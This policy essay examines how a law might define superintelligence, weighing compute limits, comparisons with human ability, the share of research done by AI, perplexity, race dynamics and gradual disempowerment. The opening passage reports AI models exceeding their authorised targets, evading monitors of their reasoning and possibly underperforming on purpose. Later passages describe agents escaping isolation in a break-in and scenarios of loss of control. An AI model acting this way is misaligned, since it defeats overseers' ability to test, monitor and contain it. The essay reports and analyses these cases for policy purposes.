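Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may be better behaved, but Mowshowitz says it was already highly aware of being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this awareness. The newer model is also better in some tests at evading systems that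 monitor its written reasoning. Its scores on one set of biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose.

A legal limit would make this problem worse by changing what developers want from a test. Developers now benefit from high scores, which impress customers. If a high score meant that a company had to stop work, the company would benefit from a low one and might make little effort to find out what its model could do at its best.

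### Comparison with people

A ban on superintelligence seems to require a comparison with human ability, since most people define the word that way. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have published two versions of the comparison. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A court would apply the wording of the Act itself, but the two descriptions show that small differences in wording could change which systems are banned.

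GPT-6.2 Astra is a good test case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for customers' hardest projects. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wants. Neither definition specifies which humans to compare the model with, so under either one Astra could plausibly count as superintelligent or not.

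| Compared with | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceeds" across "most domains" |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Very probably superintelligent | Arguably superintelligent |
| The best human experts | Arguably superintelligent | Probably not superintelligent |

The answers also depend on how domains are counted. Astra does better if algebra, geometry and number theory count as three domains than if mathematics counts as one and understanding a colleague's request counts as another. Under the broader definition, a prosecutor could argue that a product OpenAI already sells for $20 a month is a superintelligence.

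Both versions add a second test, for systems capable of disempowering humanity or overthrowing the US government. This would cover a system that was weak in most domains but dangerous in a few. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly wrote in an essay the company published in September 2026 that an AI need only surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very dangerous. Nobody can safely test directly whether an AI could overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer it from weaker evidence, such as the AI's skill at hacking or persuasion.

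Even a single comparison with people can give contradictory results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which players must work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored the same model, GPT-6 Astra, at 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps available. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing companies, but OpenAI also quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels. A law that banned human-level performance on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore allow Astra with one piece of software and prohibit it with another.

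The phrase about easy modification in the Sanders–Casar summary, which the press release omits, would help here because an official could count the higher score if the better software was easy to add. But it would also make a developer responsible for software that someone else might write later and that the developer can't test in advance.

A law could instead set the threshold by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. If a law set the threshold at a month of human work, or about 160 hours, testers would first need to find out how long people take on such tasks. Having three people each try 50 of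 them would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. Companies would probably release several new models before the testers finished.

### The share of research done by AI

If the main danger is AI that rapidly improves itself, a law could base its threshold on how much of a laboratory's research AI does. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is a rough version of such a threshold. According to HK01's *OpenAI推GPT-6.2 Astra及Sol*, a model reaches it when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher an additional, highly capable research engineer.

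A threshold based on the percentage of research done by AI would depend on how the work is counted. If AI wrote 90% of a laboratory's code but people chose every experiment, its share would be 90% measured by lines of code and zero measured by decisions. OpenAI's estimate that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how often the agents succeed, not how much of the research they do.

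The share also becomes hardest to interpret just when it matters most. Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AI can do a share *s* of the work almost instantly. People still need 100(1 − *s*) days for the rest, so the project goes

1/(1 − *s*)

times as fast. At a share of 50% it goes twice as fast, at 95% it goes 20 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast. An error of four percentage points hardly matters in the first case, but it is the whole difference between the other two. Real research would speed up less than this, because experiments still take time and computing power, but officials would have the same difficulty near full automation.

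Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce AI that surpasses people across all domains. If he is right, a legal limit on how much AI research a laboratory automates could stop one that was nowhere near superintelligence. Such a limit might still be worthwhile to someone who worries about losing control of the research itself.

### Perplexity

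OpenAI's alternative comes from Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and code, and should agree on limits that none of them will cross until people can monitor AI better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the beginning of the sentence and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it sees "I" and gives "really" a probability of 25%. It then gives "like" 50% and "chocolate" 12.5%. To find the log-perplexity, one takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages them:

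(1.39 + 0.69 + 2.08) / 3 ≈ 1.39.

Perplexity is *e* raised to this power, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. A model that gave each of the three words a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its models on code from its internal codebase that it kept out of their training. The table gives the scores reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the correct next token.

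| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

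Pachocki's case rests on the last column. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a vast amount of data, and that later methods mainly bring this intelligence out. As prediction has improved, new abilities have appeared, and no one knew beforehand which would appear at which score. He says OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A limit on perplexity could therefore cover a dangerous ability that no existing test looks for. He also warns that AI research could bring a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to improve as fast.

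The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose a limit. Nobody can show that 0.70 is safe and 0.68 is not, or the reverse. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's later essay doesn't provide either one, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

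Pachocki concedes several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Laboratories train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently, which alone can change the score. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their predicted probabilities add up to 20 for each. If the first laboratory divides the passage into 25 tokens, its average score per token is 0.8. If the second uses 20 longer tokens, its score is 1.0, and its model looks much less capable. A laboratory could switch to longer tokens to stay within a legal limit.

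This problem seems solvable. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 model on the same code. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that other laboratories divide the total by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. Both models in the example above would then get the same score. The laboratories would still need to share a set of test data and keep it out of training.

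A more serious weakness is that step-by-step reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through reasoning and other training after the first stage, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress.

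The score also has no direct connection to any task people care about. Google DeepMind researchers warn, according to PYMNTS, that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Suppose a model gives 999 tokens in a document a probability of 99% each, but gives the one token that matters, such as the dose in a prescription, only 0.1%. Its log-perplexity is about 0.02, far better than any score OpenAI has published, but it will almost certainly get the dose wrong.

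Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Text and code contain some randomness, so even a perfect predictor would not reach zero. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach this minimum, while each small improvement corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. If a law set a series of evenly spaced limits, each step could therefore allow a larger leap than the last. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggests that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of data.

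Perplexity is still useful because it responds to gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power misses, and because a model can't score well merely by having the right software around it. METR's Ajeya Cotra calls it a natural measure to track and to build limits around. It would be much more useful if Anthropic and Google published comparable scores, as Mowshowitz urges. OpenAI accepts that applying any common standard would still take some judgment.

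### Which boundaries cover GPT-6.2 Astra?

The six boundaries give very different results for the same model.

| Boundary | Does it cover GPT-6.2 Astra? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly | GPT-4 probably exceeded this in 2023 |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | Very probably | Leading developers now train with far more computing power than in 2023 |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | OpenAI earns many times this amount |
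| Tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | OpenAI rates it Critical in cybersecurity |
| "Match or exceed" people across "a broad range" | Probably | It performs at a high level in many kinds of work |
| "Exceeds" people across "most domains" | Unclear | The answer depends on which people and which domains |
| Share of AI research | Yes at OpenAI's High level, no at full automation | It speeds up research, but people still direct the work |
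| Perplexity | No | Developers have not agreed on a limit |

The boundaries already in force cover Astra, but they also cover much less capable models. That doesn't matter much now because the duties attached to them are light. A ban using the same boundaries would close down most of the frontier industry, and a ban using the broader human comparison might too. The narrower comparison leaves more room for commercial AI, but a company and a regulator could spend years in court over whether a model had passed it.

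### Rough lines and rules about process

Supporters of separate rules reply that legislators often set rough limits on things that vary continuously. In most of the United States, it is a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. A driver at 0.081% is barely more dangerous than one at 0.079%, but the limit works because the police can measure alcohol cheaply and small errors in either direction do little harm. States can also correct the limit, and many lowered theirs from 0.10% as evidence about crashes accumulated.

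This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect definition before any law. But it works less well for superintelligence, because people might not survive long enough to correct a line set too high. The sensible response is to start with a low line and raise it as evidence of safety accumulates. The drawback for companies is that more of their ordinary products would fall under strict rules for a while.

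Combining boundaries can reduce the harm from such errors. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can add models below the line. A law on superintelligence could use computing power or perplexity to decide which models need close examination, and reserve the strictest limits for models that fail it. An error in the initial measure would then lead to an unnecessary inspection rather than an unnecessary ban. This still wouldn't help if the inspectors' tests were unreliable.

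Criminal penalties require more precision. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid. A judge could reasonably hesitate to send an engineer to prison because a jury decided that a model was better than people in "most" domains. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing the tests and passing scores in advance, though developers would then know which scores to keep low.

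A law could also restrict a process, such as AI building its own successor, instead of trying to measure intelligence. In the September press release, Casar said his bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". To turn this into a rule about conduct, a law could require people to choose the aims of each new model, authorise its main training run and approve any change to its safeguards. Inspectors could check the laboratory's records and interview its staff without having to decide whether the old model or the new one was superintelligent. Amodei's proposed waiting period is another rule about process.

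However, Pachocki says OpenAI's latest models have already had meaningful design input from AI. A law that banned all such input would stop much of today's research, while one that required human approval might lead engineers to approve hundreds of changes they had no time to read. The law would therefore have to require enough staff and time for the people in charge to understand what they approve. This would be harder for an inspector to verify than a signature, but probably easier than a machine's level of intelligence.

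A rule against AI building its successor would also not limit progress made by people. Pachocki credits automation with only the smaller part of OpenAI's acceleration in 2026, so such a rule would not have restrained most of it. He recommends perplexity partly because it would measure capability however much of the research is automated. A law could combine a limit on perplexity, to cover advances made by people, with a rule restricting how much of its research a laboratory hands over to AI. Legislators would not have to define superintelligence, but they would still have to set the perplexity limit and decide which parts of the research people must do.

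## Is there one threshold that decides the outcome?

The idea of a race to superintelligence depends on a level of capability that lets whoever reaches it first decide the outcome for everyone else. This differs from a legal threshold, which only determines which rules apply to a company. If no such decisive level exists, a country or company can survive coming second, and the case for separate governance loses one of its four premises. Many foreign-policy specialists and some computer scientists doubt that it exists. Others reply that AI able to do AI research could create one, even though leads in AI currently last for weeks or months.

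### The case against a finish line

People used the phrase "AI race" for years without agreeing on what it meant. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that it could mean total world domination or "just another economic competition". In 2020, for instance, when few politicians had heard of superintelligence, a committee of the US House of Representatives recommended winning the AI race with China.

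In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* (2026), Sam Roggeveen objects that the race metaphor implies a finish line, a loser and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. He quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who thinks Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, "but not by years", and would probably follow closely if an American laboratory built superintelligence. Wang argues that unless the advantage was immediately decisive, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

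Roggeveen thinks the atomic bomb supports both sides. It mattered enormously which country built it first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. He thinks the answer for AI depends on whether it would be a greater weapon than the bomb, and on whether the United States and China are already in an existential struggle.

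*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) reminds people who expect superintelligence to give a lasting lead that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. That is far longer than any recent lead in AI, but the United States still didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, partly because it was unwilling to start a war to do so. A lead decides the outcome only if the leader uses it. A government with superintelligence might be more willing to act, because it might have less violent methods, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres through cyberattacks.

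The Lowy Institute has also published the opposite view. An article on nuclear deterrence argues that the winner's monopoly on AGI would be nearly infinite, giving each side a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other did. That conclusion follows only if the monopoly would last, which Wang disputes.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former policy chief at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation count at least five races between the United States and China:

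- the race to innovate, which includes the sprint to AGI;
- the race to put AI to work in armed forces and intelligence agencies;
- the race to spread it through the economy while managing the disruption to jobs;
- the race to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries use;
- a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid.

Kahl and Mitre think the United States may have a narrow lead in the first race and is much weaker in the other four. China, for example, installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run day and night without workers. They expect the first-mover advantage to matter less as more countries gain access to frontier models. But they still take the sprint seriously, and want Washington to enforce export controls and make sure laboratories have enough computing power.

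The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues for this view from history in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Many scholars thought that a country became dominant by nearly monopolising innovation in a few leading industries. Ding told Kevin Wang in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025) that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread new technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the most advanced inventions. The Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, compares the monopoly theory to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power, partly by training large numbers of mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools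 through one industry after another.

People who agree that diffusion matters most still disagree about who is ahead. According to The Wire China, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief claims that China is probably outpacing the United States in AI, citing more than 700 million downloads of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models and China's 54% share of the world's new industrial robots. Downloads and robots are only two parts of diffusion, so both judgments could be partly right.

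Ding's history is good evidence about technologies that people have to learn to use. Electricity spread slowly because factories had to be redesigned and workers retrained. AI might partly remove this obstacle if it could do the redesigning and training. Diffusion also shifted the balance of power over decades, whereas believers in a decisive threshold expect the outcome to be decided within months or a few years. If they are right about the speed, diffusion would be too slow to affect it.

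### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it.

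Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, partly because a breakthrough can speed up research without speeding up the steps that follow. After researchers improve a model, companies have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work to use those products. A hospital, for instance, still has to test a diagnostic system, train its doctors and decide who is liable for mistakes.

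*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power, and treats superintelligence as an incoherent concept once the two are separated. It attributes human power to the use of tools, not raw intelligence. A brilliant system without money, equipment or access to networks could do very little. Developers can also control a system whose goals they don't fully trust by auditing and monitoring it, building in fail-safes and giving it access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to misuse than stop AI from spreading, because restricting it to a few developers concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

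This is a serious objection to separate governance. If it is right, a special authority for superintelligence would regulate a category that doesn't exist, and a single licensed laboratory would be dangerous in itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which answers common misreadings and compares their view with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress by the AI Futures Project. They say that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They are also turning the argument into a book, due in 2027. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique published about a year after the original essay, repeats some of the blogger Scott Alexander's earlier points with newer evidence. It also suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether the essay is correct.

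The Hugging Face break-in is a better test. Most of the agents involved ran an internal research model that had no customers, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks protected no one from it. An AI system can therefore cause harm before the second step begins. But the agents got out because isolation and monitoring failed, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to strengthen such controls. Their main disagreement with their critics is over whether better versions of those controls would contain a far more capable system.

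### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The Cipher Brief puts the gap between the United States and China at two or three months, but gives no source for that figure.

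These numbers are strong evidence that nobody has yet gained a lead that rivals can't close. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the record of past leads would look the same if a decisive threshold existed but nobody had reached it.

The record also covers only what outsiders can measure. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A laboratory that kept its best model private for six months might have a much longer lead than public rankings show.

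Even an accurate figure for the lag doesn't tell us how large the gap in capability is, because that depends on how fast AI is improving. If two developers follow the same path and one is behind by a fixed time, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Follower's lag | Gap if capability doubles every four months | Gap if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
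| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 16 times |

The same four-month lag therefore means a twofold gap at the slower pace and a 16-fold gap at the faster one. Self-improving AI could turn a short lead into a large one because the leader would reach the faster pace first. Once the follower reached it too, the gap would stay at 16-fold.

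The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If spies, departing employees or published papers reduced the lag to one month, the gap would shrink to a factor of 2 even at the faster pace. Copying becomes harder if the leader stops releasing models and AI systems replace the staff rivals might hire. But an AI that can make discoveries quickly can probably also work out just as fast how someone else made one.

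It also assumes that the leader never hits a bottleneck. Suppose the leader runs short of chips after eight months of monthly doublings and progress nearly stops. The follower catches up four months later unless it runs short sooner. In that case, whoever has the most chips gains the lasting advantage. In a later Foreign Affairs article, Kahl puts the American share of global AI computing power at about 70% and the Chinese share at about 10%. A sevenfold advantage in computing power may be a better predictor of who would win a long contest than a lead of a few months in models.

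Finally, nobody knows how much of an advantage a factor of 16 would be. If it means the leader's AI can complete tasks that take a person 16 weeks, while the rival's can complete only one-week tasks, the advantage would be huge in writing software but might be smaller in breaking a blockade. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to turn its better AI into better weapons or economic control before the follower reached the same level. At the faster pace it would have four months, and a navy can't build many ships in that time. The threat is more plausible in areas such as cyberattacks, where the leader could act without building anything physical.

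### Does AI research already sustain itself?

The factor of 16 requires progress to become four times as fast. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Economists now treat this as a quantitative question. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, but each new algorithm may be harder to find than the last.

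Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. The answer depends on the product of three quantities:

1. How much more efficient do algorithms become in the long run when research effort rises by 1%? Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 1%, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
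2. How much does more efficient code and training improve the models? They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
3. How much does one extra point on the index raise research effort? This is the most uncertain quantity, so they calculate how large it would need to be.

For the feedback to sustain itself, a 1% improvement must lead to at least another 1%. Since 1 ÷ 0.065 is about 15, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

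To estimate the present figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, so the feedback dies out after bringing the total to roughly 2.4%.

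Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes the conclusion look safer. But they also think the feedback is strengthening, and gains in recent months could be much faster than the average since early 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists estimates of this rate for frontier models, ranging from 2.5x to 10x a year. The table below repeats the paper's calculation with some of these estimates and leaves everything else unchanged.

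| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | No |
| 3 times | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times | 13% | No |
| 10 times | 7% | Yes |

If the highest estimate is right, AI research already sustains its own acceleration. The estimates cover different parts of the training process, and research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again, so the highest estimate isn't a reason to believe this is happening. But it does leave only a small margin for error in concluding that AI research hasn't reached this point. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, say in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

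Even a self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily create a decisive lead. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI may progress fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. A laboratory could then gain an enormous lead in software but almost none in managing factories or negotiating with governments. A lead in software would still be dangerous in cybersecurity.

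The acceleration might also be brief. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Some better algorithms help only when a laboratory has more computing power, in which case AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Local opposition to data centres can lengthen the wait. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

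Despite these doubts, Cunningham and colleagues think a fast acceleration could turn relatively small gaps in technical skill into large gaps in power between companies or countries. This is the strongest reply to Wang and Drexel, who correctly observe that leads have been short. The length of a lead matters less if progress is about to speed up.

### What Anthropic's 26% measures

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others argued in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research could greatly speed it up. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but AI systems can be copied, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Those systems would then help build better ones. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests that this feedback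 could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less.

Some of their evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. The rise is large, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. By the earlier formula for partly automated research, a 26% share would also make research only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect may be larger because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller if the automated part is mostly routine.

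*AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (정, 2026) reports that 22 researchers think that within two years AI could automate most research projects that take people months. They still treat an intelligence explosion as uncertain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they say limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) notes that they also concede its effects might take time to reach the outside world, because somebody would have to build supply chains for new technologies.

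InfoCom lists three dangers that the authors see in an intelligence explosion. AI could make pandemics or attacks on infrastructure possible before society has adapted, people could permanently lose control of the systems doing the research, and a small lead could become decisive. Even the prospect of such a lead might start a war. Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, so their companies aren't committed to any of this. It is still significant that senior people at two rival laboratories think a small lead might become decisive, although both laboratories have a commercial interest in convincing people that their technology is extraordinarily powerful.

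The threshold for an intelligence explosion may not be visible in a model's test scores. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the threshold for an epidemic, in which a disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person on average. AI research amplifies itself when the feedback from each improvement is stronger than the growing difficulty of finding the next. The threshold need not fall at a particular level of capability. Research can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without crossing it. When the paper's model is extended to several laboratories, sharing improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is, so an intelligence explosion doesn't require one laboratory to pull away from the others.

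This is a reason for regulators to measure the research process as well as the models. Hinton and colleagues want companies to report the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, how they divide their research spending and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much of the same information, including how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers, and found almost no data on that spending. But better data may not settle the dispute. CSET reports that experts disagree about whether progress will accelerate or plateau because they make different assumptions about how AI research works. Two experts could therefore each find the same 26% figure consistent with what they already believed.

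### A catastrophe without a winner

AI could need special rules to prevent a catastrophe even if nobody gains a decisive lead, though people sometimes argue that it wouldn't. Kahl and Mitre doubt that being first will be decisive, but they count losing control of a superintelligent system among the dangers of a race to the bottom. They recommend, among other things, cooperating with China on incidents and safety practices.

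The two claims allow four combinations:

| | Somebody gains a decisive lead | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control of AI** | One government or company dominates the others | Countries and companies keep competing, as with earlier technologies |
| **People lose control of AI** | The leader's own system escapes and takes over | One of many rivals has a fatal accident, or control slips away gradually |

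Evidence that leads are short makes the left-hand column less likely, so a world of many close competitors might be safer from a dictator. The same evidence is little help in determining which row we are in, and short leads might make an accident more likely. A leader only seven weeks ahead has little time to spend on safety before a rival passes it. In the earlier examples, Amodei's 60-day waiting period would set a laboratory's research back by between 15 and 42 days, so a laboratory that adopted it alone could lose most of a typical lead. A smaller lead also means fewer precautions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

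It helps in some ways if the leading developer is only slightly ahead. Other developers would be able to study a dangerous ability soon after it first appeared. Several comparable systems might also help people contain one that escaped, but only if the others are reliable. If every laboratory trains its models by similar methods, they may all have the same faults.

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, a gradual loss of control like the one imagined in *The Silent Consensus* could extend well beyond companies. The paper argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers have to take some account of what people want when workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire.

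Suppose AI does more of this work. A company that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and a government that taxes the AI companies needs less tax from ordinary people. Both decisions may look sensible, but the government now depends more on the companies than on its citizens, who have less power to object if it cuts their benefits. Some oil-producing states show a milder version of this problem, since rulers who can live off oil revenue have less reason to bargain with taxpayers. Each change also encourages others. Wealthy AI-run companies can pay for lobbying, and AI-written media can shift public opinion about whether any of this is a problem.

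In this account, no single model has to be superintelligent, deceive anyone or improve itself, and there is no moment when somebody wins. The argument doesn't establish how likely this outcome is. People could still own the companies, vote for higher taxes on them and use their own AI advisers to defend their interests. Laws today protect many people who have no economic power, such as retired people and children. But those laws depend on voters and officials who care about these groups, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that this support would weaken too.

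A law that applied only above a certain level of intelligence would not prevent this danger, because the danger would come from widespread adoption, which Ding considers the way for a country to win. A government could ban superintelligence and spread weaker AI through its economy faster than any rival, and its citizens could still lose control. Separate rules for superintelligence may be necessary, but people who share this worry would also want rules for commercial AI competition, for example to keep people in charge of courts, elections and armed forces.

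### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

AI already causes harm that doesn't depend on any threshold. Employers use biased software to screen job applicants, and fraudsters use AI to imitate people's voices. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) worried that politicians would neglect problems like these to focus on a speculative one. He recommended that leaders ask whether concern about superintelligence was diverting resources from existing problems, justifying policies with serious downsides, or excluding people from the debate.

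He gave examples for each question. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 applied only to future models more powerful than those on the market, and largely spared the companies from answering for the reliability and economic effects of their current products. Licences for training advanced AI could burden small businesses and open-source developers. When governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they discuss it in bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil-rights groups and poorer countries are absent.

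James O'Sullivan made a similar charge in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, arguing that the prospect of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Others suspect that AI companies profit from this distraction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the story of a race with China because it served their interests. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win "the AI War".

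Some of O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts look weaker now. He thought companies would find it hard to sustain spending that was rising by hundreds of millions of dollars, but The Cipher Brief now puts American technology companies' AI investment at more than $500 billion a year. He also said leaders should wait for evidence that superintelligence was more than science fiction. There is still no proof that anyone can build it, but the speed of progress since then makes it much harder to dismiss. His point about limited attention doesn't depend on these doubts, because a legislative committee that spends a month on superintelligence still can't spend that month on hiring software.

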